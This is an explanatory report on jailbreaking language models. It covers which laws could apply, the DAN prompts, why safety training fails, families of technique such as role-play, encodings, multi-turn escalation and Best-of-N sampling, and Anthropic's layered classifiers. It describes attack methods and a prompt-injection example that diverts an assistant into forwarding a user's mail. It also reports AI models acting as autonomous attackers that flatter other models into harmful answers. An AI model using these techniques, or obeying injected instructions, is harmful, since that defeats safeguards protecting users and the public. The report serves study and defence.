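# Jailbreaking language models and why a ban is hard to enforce

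## What jailbreaking is and which laws could apply to it

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to write replies to whatever a person types. Services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. The providers of these services try to stop the models from giving certain answers, such as working malware or directions for building a weapon. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get an answer that its provider meant to block.

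Governments now take single jailbreaks seriously. In June 2026, the United States put export controls on two new models from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, after officials learned of a jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It is much less clear which law, if any, a person breaks by typing a jailbreak prompt.

### The path of one request

Suppose a user asks a commercial chatbot to write ransomware, a program that scrambles a victim's files until the victim pays. Four safeguards can apply to this request.

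The request first goes to an input classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that reads text and blocks what it classifies as harmful. Anthropic lists ransomware among the uses that the classifiers around its Claude Fable 5 model should always block. When they block a request, the user gets a notice and the request goes to an older, less capable model.

If the classifier lets the request through, it reaches the model. The provider has trained the model to refuse requests of this kind, which is called safety training, and in most cases it does. If the model starts to write the code anyway, an output classifier reads the reply and can stop it. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a short paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, also mentions a classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally.

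The remaining safeguard is review after the conversation ends. In a 2025 safeguards plan, Anthropic described running more powerful classifiers offline to look for signs of jailbreaking. It also combines automated systems with human review to enforce its rules, and it built one tool so that it can be switched off for accounts that show signs of misuse. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, an analysis by the business consultancy Forrester, lists mandatory 30-day retention of all Fable 5 traffic, which would give reviewers about a month of material to search.

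"Safeguards" covers all of this, along with limits on who gets access and bans on accounts that break the rules. Anthropic relies on these layers together and does not expect any one of them to be enough by itself.

A jailbreak acts on the safeguards that read text during the conversation. With a closed model, which people can reach only through its provider's service, the user controls little besides the prompt, which has to get past the input classifier, the model and the output classifier. If the model answers but the output classifier blocks the answer, the user receives nothing. Later monitoring can lead a reviewer to ban the account, but by then the user already has the answer.

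With an open-weight model, however, anyone can download the trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves), run the model on their own machine and alter it. The provider's classifiers and reviewers do not monitor that copy. The copy comes with the model's safety training, but the user can change that too.

Even a provider with full control of its service has trouble deciding what to block, because many requests are dual use, meaning they can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. Anthropic sorts computer-security requests into four groups. The prohibited group includes ransomware. The high-risk group includes writing code that exploits a software weakness, which is everyday work for the testers whom companies hire to attack their own systems. Fable 5's classifiers aim to block both groups. The low-risk group includes looking for weaknesses that other tools can already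 find, and the classifiers allow much of this but still block a large fraction. The last group includes debugging and routine patching, which the classifiers should allow. Blocking one of these harmless requests is called a false positive.

Anthropic deliberately accepts many of these errors. It sets the classifiers to block any request that does not look very clearly safe, and calls the probably harmless requests blocked this way a safety margin. It concedes that, in the high-risk group, legitimate and harmful requests differ in who is doing the work and who authorised it. A prompt does not reliably reveal either, which is a problem for a classifier and would be for a court too.

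### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak unblocks only one or a few behaviours, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a wide range of prohibited requests. Anthropic also describes minor jailbreaks, which only unblock answers in the safety margin, meaning those the provider was blocking out of caution.

There is no settled definition of a "universal" jailbreak. CNAS calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text works on many different requests, even in unrelated fields, so one wrapper might unlock both cyberattacks and chemical weapons. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards plan addressed a narrower kind, a technique that extracts detailed and accurate answers to most questions within a single domain. When Anthropic invited people to attack a prototype of its classifiers, the test was whether one jailbreak could get all ten forbidden questions answered.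 The significance of an announcement that nobody has found a universal jailbreak therefore depends on the test used, and many narrower jailbreaks could exist even if the announcement is true.

The harm a jailbreak can do depends on its capability gain rather than its breadth. Capability gain is what the jailbreak lets a person do beyond what other available tools already allow. If a weaker model or an ordinary search would have produced the same answer, the jailbreak has done little more than embarrass the provider.

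### Prompt injection, stolen accounts and unlocked phones

Three other practices get mixed up with jailbreaking, and the legal position differs for each.

In prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a page that contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's mail to a stranger. The user has done nothing wrong and is the victim. Prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap. In a survey of attacks on AI systems that carry out tasks, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) separate the route by which hostile text enters from the aim of the person who wrote it. They count a prompt injection as a jailbreak only when it gets past an explicit safety policy, so hidden text that diverts the assistant from one permitted task to another does not qualify.

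Using a stolen account is a simpler legal case. A person who logs in with someone else's password or access key has entered the service without permission, whatever they then type and even if the model works exactly as its provider intended. Laws against hacking fit this well. The main US federal one is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), and its text in GovInfo's *Title 18* includes an offence of trafficking in passwords with intent to defraud. If someone steals an account and then jailbreaks the model, a conviction might rest entirely on the theft, so it would not show that the prompting was a crime.

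People used the word "jailbreaking" for phones before they used it for chatbots. Phone owners jailbreak their own devices by removing restrictions that the maker built into the software, and the change lasts. Jailbreaking a closed model does not change the model, so the next user meets the same safeguards. Retraining an open-weight model so that it stops refusing is much closer to jailbreaking a phone.

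### Breaking a usage policy

Every large provider has a usage policy, a set of rules on what users may ask for or do. Anthropic's policy, for example, forbids creating malware and bypassing security controls without authorisation, with an exception for security research on systems the researcher owns or has permission to test. Most jailbreaks aimed at harmful answers would break a rule like this.

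A usage policy is a private contract between the provider and the user. If the user breaks it, the provider can close the account or sue for compensation or a court order to stop. The state does not prosecute people for breach of contract. In May 2022 the US Department of Justice said that violating an access restriction in a website's terms of service was not enough on its own to warrant hacking charges. It said the same about embellishing a dating profile against the site's rules.

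The contract may not be worth much to the provider either. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, by a computer scientist and a law professor (Henderson and Lemley, 2024), is the fullest treatment of the question. Forming the contract is the easy part, because most US courts hold users to a site's terms if the site gave reasonable notice of them and a conspicuous link. By 2024 the big services did at least that much, and people had to accept Claude's terms before opening an account.

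Enforcing the contract is harder. A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, so a provider has no contract claim against someone who gets a model's output from another person. The same problem arises with open-weight models, which people regularly re-upload with the licence changed or missing. Damages are difficult to prove when the provider does not claim to own the text its model produced. Federal copyright law may also override some contract claims under the doctrine of copyright preemption, which blocks state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Courts disagree about how far the doctrine goes. Henderson and Lemley think it most threatens terms that restrict competitors, and that a ban on making malicious code is more likely to survive because it protects public safety rather than just controlling copying.

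As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no provider that had sought money or a court order for a breach of its terms, although some had suspended accounts. Lawmakers still rely on these contracts. California's AI Transparency Act, for example, requires providers to include in their licences a duty to keep the system able to label its output as AI-made. Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislatures to separate good uses of AI from bad ones by statute rather than leave this to companies' terms. They admit that this would give providers even fewer tools against misuse.

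### What makes conduct a crime

To convict someone of a crime, the prosecution usually has to prove that they did the forbidden act and that they did it with the required state of mind, such as intention, knowledge or carelessness.

The CFAA shows how both work. One of its clauses makes it an offence to obtain information by "intentionally" getting into a computer without permission, or by going further into it than one's permission allows. Accessing the computer is the act, and "intentionally" describes the state of mind. In the statute's provisions on damage, the maximum sentence depends largely on the state of mind. A first offender who sends a program or command to a computer and intentionally damages it faces up to ten years in prison if the harm reaches a threshold such as $5,000 of losses in a year. Someone who intentionally breaks in and recklessly damages the computer faces up to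 five years if the harm is that large. Someone who intentionally breaks in and causes damage and loss, but neither intends the damage nor is reckless about it, faces up to one year.

The act of jailbreaking consists of typing words into a service that the user is usually allowed to use. The user's state of mind is harder to establish, because a novelist, a safety researcher, a bored teenager and an extortionist could all send the same prompt. A law that punished the prompt regardless of purpose would cover all four. If the law required a harmful purpose, prosecutors would need evidence from outside the prompt.

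Existing law offers four routes to a person who jailbreaks a model:

- Contract law. The provider enforces its usage policy by closing the account or suing, which works only against people who accepted the terms.
- Hacking law. The CFAA covers seven kinds of conduct and carries both civil and criminal penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law*. The doubt is whether a legitimate user who gets a forbidden answer has gone anywhere they were not authorised to go, and Henderson and Lemley find it "a stretch" to call that hacking.
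- Anti-circumvention law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems* sets out, forbids bypassing a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, and separately forbids supplying tools for the purpose. To use it against a jailbreak, somebody would have to show that a model's refusal is such a lock and that there is a copyrighted work behind it.
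- Ordinary criminal law, applied to the harm done. If someone uses a chatbot's answer to break into a company's network, the break-in can be a crime, and how they obtained the answer need not matter.

### Illegal, detectable and within reach

There are three separate questions: whether conduct is illegal, whether anyone can detect it, and whether a court or the police can reach the person responsible.

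A hypothetical from Henderson and Lemley involves all three. A group inside the United States uses a version of ChatGPT that needs no login, and connects through VPNs, which disguise where a connection comes from. The group pastes in social media posts, collects the model's replies and posts them to real users as part of a disinformation campaign. OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, sues the group's leaders for breach of contract. Henderson and Lemley ask whether the claim would survive preemption, and conclude that it might. Before it could sue, though, OpenAI would have to notice the campaign, which the scenario describes as difficult to detect, and then identify people who never opened an account.

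Monitoring may flag someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to write a more convincing villain, though that user has probably broken a usage policy and no criminal law. Someone who removes the safety training from an open-weight model at home might one day break the law, but no provider would see it happen. A provider that does detect a jailbreak may still know little about the user. When the June 2026 export controls required Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two newest models, the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and it suspended both models for everyone.

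## "Do Anything Now" and later methods: how jailbreaks work

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. By early January 2023, users were passing around a prompt that told it to play a character called DAN, short for "do anything now", who did not have to follow OpenAI's rules. ChatGPT often answered questions as DAN that it would otherwise have refused. As OpenAI updated its models, people kept writing new versions of the prompt.

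### A year of shared prompts

For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people had posted between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from 14 sources across Reddit, the chat platform Discord, prompt-sharing websites and existing datasets. The researchers identified 1,405 of them, about 9%, as jailbreaks, relying mostly on users' own labels. As a check, three people classified a sample of 400 prompts and agreed with one another almost perfectly.

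Shen and colleagues then grouped the jailbreaks by similar wording and found 131 clusters, which they called "communities". About nine in ten contained fewer than nine prompts, and these small clusters lasted 42 days on average. The 11 larger ones lasted 208 days on average and spread across many more sites.

Most of the people involved were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak, 79% did so only once. But 28 accounts kept refining and sharing them for more than 100 days, and one Discord user posted 36 over 250 days. Members of some Discord groups asked each other not to repost prompts in public, to avoid detection, and one cluster took 142 days to reach Reddit. (Whether a law could forbid this kind of sharing is partly a question about free speech.)

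To test the prompts, Shen and colleagues took five from each of the 11 large clusters and combined them with 390 questions that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited. They gave each combination to six models five times. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, answered 41% of the questions with no jailbreak, 69% with an average jailbreak and 99.8% with the best one.

The 41% is high partly because the questions included requests for legal opinions and political campaign material, which GPT-3.5 mostly answered even without a jailbreak. For questions about illegal activity, the three figures were 5%, 52% and 100%, which gives a better idea of what a jailbreak added. Five of the prompts worked more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and the newer GPT-4, and the earliest of these had been online for over 240 days.

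In November 2023 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-3.5, and the average success rate of the same prompts fell from 67% to 10%. The new version would not even add one and one if the question came inside a known jailbreak. Shen and colleagues concluded that OpenAI had probably added an undisclosed safeguard that reacted to the jailbreak text itself. They easily got around it by changing about a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, which raised the best success rate from 48% back to 86%.

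### Two reasons safety training fails

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, a stage called pretraining. They then train it to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argue in *Jailbroken* that this process leaves two weaknesses.

They call one of them competing objectives. Training rewards a model for continuing text plausibly, for doing what the user asks and for refusing harmful requests. These objectives usually don't conflict, but a user can write a prompt in which refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or continuing the text in a very unlikely way. Both push the model towards answering, and only the safety training pushes it towards refusing.

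The other weakness is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more text, and more varied text, than safety training, so the model learns to do many things that nobody has trained it to refuse. It may answer a harmful request written in a form that it can process but that its safety training never included.

Wei and colleagues tested both ideas by using them to build new attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The test included 32 harmful requests from the two companies' own red-teaming (attacks made with permission to find weaknesses), so the companies had specifically worked to block them. The new attacks succeeded on all 32, and on more than 96% of all requests tested.

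Wei and colleagues' control experiments are better evidence for the explanation itself. One attack placed restrictions on the model's wording that a normal refusal would have broken. When they reversed those restrictions and left the rest of the prompt alone, GPT-4 gave no forbidden answers. So the prompt's length or strangeness alone does not explain why the attack worked.

But none of this shows what happens inside the model. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two-part account a "prominent hypothesis" and says that researchers still don't understand well enough why safeguards fail against particular attacks. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests the mismatch idea further by combining techniques that a model can resist individually, on the theory that a combination falls further outside what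 safety training covered.

Wei and colleagues also predicted that making models bigger would not solve the problem. The conflict between objectives comes from what developers reward in training, and size does not change that. A more capable model can also handle more kinds of input, so the mismatch may get worse unless safety training covers those inputs too. They concluded that safeguards need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a simple filter cannot block a coded message that only the model can decode. Providers have since put much work into separate classifiers, partly for this reason.

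### The main families of technique

In a **role-play** jailbreak, the user asks the model to play a character who would answer. DAN works mainly through competing objectives, because the prompt is full of instructions for playing the part and a reply in character naturally continues the text. Role-play is hard to filter because so much of it is harmless. Shen and colleagues found that most jailbreak prompts were close in meaning to ordinary prompts for games and stories.

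In **persuasion**, the user makes the request in plain language and adds a reason to grant it, such as research, staff training or a professional need. As with other dual-use requests, an honest user might give the same reason, and refusing that person would be unhelpful.

**Unusual languages and encodings.** The user translates the request into a less common language or disguises it in a code or cipher. This is the clearest case of mismatched generalization, because large models learn many languages and codes during pretraining, while safety training examples are mostly ordinary text.

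Disguising a request can also make the answer worse, because the model has to decode the request as well as answer it. Researchers call this loss of quality the jailbreak tax. If the tax were large, even a successful jailbreak might add little to what an attacker could do. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) measured the tax for 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models and found that it shrinks as the models become more capable. Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost very little under nearly all the attacks. The tests used harmless biology questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones and covered only one company's models. Still, a provider should not assume that a jailbroken model will give poor answers.

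**Gradual multi-turn requests.** The conversation starts with something harmless and moves towards the forbidden topic in small steps, each of which looks reasonable after the one before. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey that also tests attacks, suggests that gradual requests succeed because safety training data consists mostly of short, single exchanges. A filter that reads one message at a time would also have trouble, since no single message has to look harmful.

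**Text found by automated search.** A program tries many changes to a prompt and keeps those that bring the model closer to a harmful answer. Some programs guide the search with the model's internal numbers, which requires an open-weight model, though the resulting text sometimes works on other models too. The text often looks like gibberish, so it is probably very unlike anything in the safety training, but a filter for improbable text can easily catch it. Other programs use only the model's replies, so they can attack a closed model.

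Attackers usually combine jailbreak techniques. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 basic ones for *AI Security Leaderboard*, a set of tests by the safety research organisation FAR.AI. Most came from published papers, code repositories and online forums. By the researchers' count, these techniques can be combined into more than 100 million different attacks.

### Why repeated attempts matter

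A model that refuses a harmful request 999 times out of 1,000 sounds safe, but the user can keep asking.

Let p be the probability that a single try succeeds, so that it fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next, the probability that all N of them fail is (1 − p)^N. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore:

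1 − (1 − p)^N

If each jailbreak attempt has a 0.1% chance of working, independent of the others, the chance of at least one success is about 63% after 1,000 attempts and about 95% after 3,000. A user who wants one harmful answer needs only one success, and a short program can send thousands of prompts.

In practice the tries may not be independent. Chatbots normally choose their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different replies. With the randomness switched off, an identical prompt gets much the same reply every time, and a thousand tries reveal little more than one. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that repeated tries are genuinely different only if the prompt is changed at random or the model or its defences behave randomly. It recommends that researchers always check how many distinct replies they received before trusting such a figure.

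The provider can also cut the series short by banning the account. If it does so after 50 suspicious prompts, the user can't send the other 950 from that account.

Another error is to put the average probability for a set of requests into the formula, which applies to each request separately. Suppose half of a set of harmful requests succeed with probability 0.01 per try, and the other half with probability 0.00001. The average is about 0.005, which would give a success rate of over 99% after 1,000 tries at each request. The actual rate would be roughly 50%, because those tries would break nearly all of the easier half but only about 1% of the harder half.

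### What Best-of-N measured

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested repeated attempts on the leading models of December 2024. For each of 159 harmful requests, they kept sending variants with small random changes to how it was written until one got a harmful answer or they reached 10,000 tries. They also read every apparent success themselves. This matters because an automatic grader that makes occasional mistakes will eventually report a false success if it grades enough replies.

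Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of the requests when each was asked once, in its plain form. This rose to 41% with 100 varied tries per request and 78% with 10,000. OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 89% with 10,000 tries.

After 500 tries on the three main text models, varied prompts had succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often as resending the same prompt unchanged. Luck also played a large part. When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful prompt again, it got a harmful answer only about 20% of the time. The search worked by finding prompts with better odds and making many attempts, rather than by finding one that worked reliably.

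The measured success rates rise much more slowly than the simple formula predicts. If every request had the same probability of success, a 41% success rate after 100 tries would imply about 0.5% per try, and 1,000 tries would succeed on more than 99% of requests. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10,000 tries still failed on 22% of them.

Hughes and colleagues found that the results roughly followed a power law:

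−log(success rate) = a × N^(−b)

Here a and b are constants fitted to each model. The left side is zero when every request succeeds and grows as the success rate falls. Based on the two figures above, each tenfold increase in tries cuts the left side by nearly half for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Hughes and colleagues used this pattern to predict the success rate at 10,000 tries from the first 1,000 on text prompts, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

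In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained the curve. Using the same data, they confirmed that each individual request follows the simple formula, so the chance that it has never succeeded falls exponentially with the number of tries. The average falls more slowly because a small share of requests have an extremely low chance of success on each try. The easy requests succeed early, and after that the average depends on how many very hard ones are left.

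They proved that a power law with exponent b appears only if the number of requests with success probability close to p varies in proportion to p^(b−1) as p approaches zero. This also explained why a small Llama model from Meta had been jailbroken faster than any power law would predict. Every request had succeeded within the allowed number of tries, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the curve.

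*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the curve is a clean power law. Other researchers had reported that success starts to rise exponentially once N is large enough. *Escaping Alignment* finds that this rise could reflect the limited number of requests in the test sets. Every finite set has a hardest request, and once only that request is left, the curve has to follow the simple formula again. The dispute matters to anyone who extrapolates from a short test to a determined attacker, although nobody doubts that more tries help.

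The survey by Xu and colleagues tested 13 attacks on later models, and Best-of-N did worst. It succeeded on 4.5% of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 3.5% of those to OpenAI's o1-mini. Better safety training probably explains some of this, but so does the smaller number of tries. On a small Llama model, Xu and colleagues used about 29,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per request, far too few for 10,000 tries. They succeeded 11% of the time, while Hughes and colleagues had reached 94% on a similar model. The low figures therefore don't show that 10,000 tries would fail today.

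### Which techniques still work

Xu and colleagues ran their 13 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025. On average, the attacks succeeded 59% of the time against GPT-3.5, 23% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 17% against o1-mini. One attack based on automated search succeeded 95% of the time against GPT-3.5, 5% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0% against o1-mini.

Newer models were not always safer, though. Attacks on Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from 2025, succeeded 62% of the time on average, slightly more often than attacks on GPT-3.5. Some attacks still worked well against the strongest models. One that hides the request inside an ordinary-looking task succeeded on 79.5% of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A multi-turn attack succeeded on 35.5% of requests to the same model and 53% of requests to o1-mini.

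The most detailed figures for more recent models come from *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. Franco tested three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests and counted an answer as a jailbreak only if at least four of five AI judges from different companies rated it harmful. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

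| Technique | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises, including encodings and role-play templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| A single persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated rewriting by an AI (incomplete runs) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not tested |
| Branching search by an AI | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Fixed disguises hardly work any more on the two models tested against them. These disguises include DAN-style role-play, which had succeeded most of the time on GPT-3.5. This fits the explanation from Wei and colleagues quite well. A developer can reduce the mismatch by adding encodings and well-known templates to the safety training. A request in ordinary language with a plausible reason is harder to block, because any training that blocks it will tend to block honest users as well.

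Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, was the worst at resisting the two techniques that all three faced. Franco tested it with a different AI attacker, so the comparison is inexact, and Franco says the evidence supports the direction of the change but not its exact size. But Fable 5.1 was much better than Fable 5 at resisting branching search on requests related to child safety.

Fable 5's good results also depend on how often it returned a blank reply. It did so for 44% of the attempts in the two shared tests, against 9% for Opus 4.8. Among the attempts that got a reply, branching search succeeded 9.7% of the time on Fable 5 and 10.1% on Opus 4.8. For safety, a blank reply still counts as a successful block, but a model that returns so many may well be blocking legitimate requests too, which Franco's tests did not measure.

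These percentages are small, but they add up to 620 harmful answers from Fable 5 and about 1,300 from each of the other two. No one has checked the AI judges' decisions against human ones on a large scale. Franco also did not model the full set of safeguards around a commercial service, which would lower the rates.

Timm and colleagues looked for a more serious kind of jailbreak, the universal jailbreak, which they defined as one that worked on more than 75% of the test requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. In July 2026 they tried 1,000 random combinations of their 67 techniques, and 500 combinations designed with experts' help, on four leading models.

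Against Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's xAI, 63 of the random combinations and 385 of the expert ones were universal. Against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the numbers were 18 and 231. Timm and colleagues estimate that finding one universal jailbreak by random search costs about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. They found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

This does not contradict Franco's results for Fable 5. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which worked best for Franco. A model can also have many narrow jailbreaks without a universal one.

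Timm and colleagues also expected prompts copied word for word from the internet to do poorly, because providers patch the ones that circulate widely. So they wrote a new prompt based on the idea behind each technique. OpenAI's November 2023 update stopped the known prompts, but many worked again after moderate rewording.

How a model handles direct requests is a poor guide to how well it resists jailbreaks. Mia and colleagues, whose survey covers 116 attacks, ran their own tests on two small models. Without added defences, both models helped with fewer than 4% of plainly worded harmful requests. Nine kinds of jailbreak, tested on a different set of requests, had an average success rate of 34%, and the most effective reached 76%.

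### AI systems that find jailbreaks

The two strongest techniques in Franco's table both use an AI system to write the prompts. The system reads the target's refusal, rewrites the request and tries again. Most successes came in the first one or two rounds, with no human expert involved.

*Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) showed how little preparation jailbreaking takes. The attackers were four reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Each received one set of instructions, then held ten-turn conversations with nine target models without further human help. The attackers tried to get detailed answers to 70 harmful requests.

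The attackers used much the same methods as people. Flattery and building rapport appeared in 85% of the messages that Hagendorff and colleagues analysed for tactics, an educational or research setting in 69%, and a hypothetical situation in 66%. The conversation made a big difference. When the researchers made the requests directly, even the weakest target gave the most harmful grade of answer only about 4% of the time.

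People often quote the headline success rate of 97% without explaining it. It means that for 68 of the 70 requests, at least one attacker got the most harmful grade of answer from at least one target. Results for single targets varied widely. DeepSeek-V3 gave such an answer to 90% of the requests, GPT-4o to 61% and Claude 4 Sonnet to 2.9%, or two requests out of 70. The 97% is a fair description of what someone could get by trying every available model, but it is a poor guide to any one of them.

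*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites a study of 214,271 attack attempts by 1,674 participants in 30 security challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for manual ones. Those were exercises, so the rates don't carry over to commercial services. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey with later additions, describes small models that researchers trained to find jailbreaks. Even some with only a billion parameters, tiny by current standards, could jailbreak much larger models.

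AI systems have also started to improve the search methods. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents with access to the internals of an open-weight safety model devised attack algorithms that succeeded up to 80% of the time, while more than 30 existing algorithms reached 50% at most.

Human knowledge still helps. In tests by Timm and colleagues on Grok 4.5, about 6% of combinations chosen at random were universal, compared with 77% of those chosen with expert guidance. This comparison didn't include a capable AI attacker, so it doesn't show whether the experts would beat one.

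Providers could try to train their models to refuse to attack other models. Hagendorff and colleagues saw some signs that this might work. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes withdrew from a conversation on ethical grounds once its target had given in, and Qwen3 often got confused and began arguing for safety instead. Franco avoided the problem by running the attacks with open-weight models that no longer refused requests.

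## Constitutional Classifiers: how far defences can be hardened

Anthropic has published detailed tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, which back up its models' safety training. The tests concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they don't show how well the method would work against harmful requests in general.

### From written rules to a classifier

The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary English that describe permitted and forbidden content. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, permit explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, but forbid help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. Spelling out what is allowed helps keep the classifier from blocking everything that mentions a chemical.

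Anthropic uses a language model to turn these rules into training examples. The model, which has not been trained to refuse, writes requests in every category and answers them. Anthropic multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It also has a model invent new attacks, and it adds harmless requests. It then trains smaller or similar-sized language models to tell the harmful examples from the harmless ones. If a new danger appears, staff can change the rules and generate new examples.

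In the 2025 design, one classifier reads the prompt and another reads the reply. Checking the reply is awkward because a chatbot displays its answer while it is still writing. After each token, the output classifier therefore estimates

p(the complete reply is harmful | the tokens so far)

and the system cuts the reply off if this probability passes a set threshold. The user keeps whatever had already appeared.

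### The 2025 tests

Anthropic first tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to attack it through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 people actively took part, and Anthropic estimates that they spent more than 3,000 hours on it.

To win the full reward, a participant needed one jailbreak that got answers to all ten forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. None of the 113 reports contained such a jailbreak, although nine got more than six answers. When Anthropic required the same detail as an unguarded model, no participant got more than six answers, even with all of that person's reports combined.

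One report seemed to succeed at first, but the cause was a fault in the surrounding software, which sent up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. Several of the best-scoring reports relied instead on weaknesses in the grading, either by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless or by getting answers so long that they matched the marking scheme.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it too strict to sell. Anthropic built a more lenient version and ran an automated test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the share that worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, refusals of real users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, too small a change to distinguish from chance. The extra refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions. Computing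 costs rose by 23.7%.

Anthropic also measured how much each layer contributed, using a sample of prompts from the human test, and found that the classifiers accounted for nearly all of the reduction in harmful answers. A model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to only about 16% of the prompts, because participants had already toned down many of the questions. Safety training reduced the rate to 14%, adding an input classifier reduced it to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%.

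### The public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic gave the public a week to try to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours trying and had more than 300,000 chats with the model.

Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

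The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while someone trying to make a weapon would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use, it could have investigated accounts that kept triggering them and retrained the classifiers once it understood an attack.

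### The January 2026 version

Further testing exposed two weaknesses in the 2025 design. An attacker could scatter the pieces of a forbidden request through a longer, harmless text and have the model reassemble them. An attacker could also get the model to disguise its reply so that it looked harmless to a classifier that checked the reply without the prompt.

Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the prompt. This worked better but cost 50% more to run. To save money, Anthropic then added a cheaper classifier that checks every exchange first and passes on only the suspicious ones.

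In the final version, the first check is a linear probe. It multiplies each of the model's activations (its internal numbers) by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability:

p(harmful) = σ(W · ψ + b)

Here ψ denotes the activations, W the weights and b a constant, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The probe adds almost no computation, because the model computes the activations anyway. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The system then combines the two raw scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. The combination performs better than either one alone, since they tend to make different mistakes.

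Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a computing overhead of about 1%. The table compares the four designs that Anthropic tested against human attackers. A "high-risk" flaw is an attack that got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Cost relative to the 2025 design | High-risk flaws found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
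|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (2025) | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier (final) | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found one high-risk flaw, after 30 hours, but no universal jailbreak. CNAS presents this as the first time testers had failed to find a universal jailbreak in Anthropic's defences. The 2025 prototype had also passed its test without one, but only by refusing 44% of traffic. The real advance is the final version's much lower refusal rate, about one request in 2,000.

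The improvement in security is harder to measure because testers found so few flaws. If they had kept finding flaws at the 2025 design's rate, they would have expected about four in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The designs also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards along the way.

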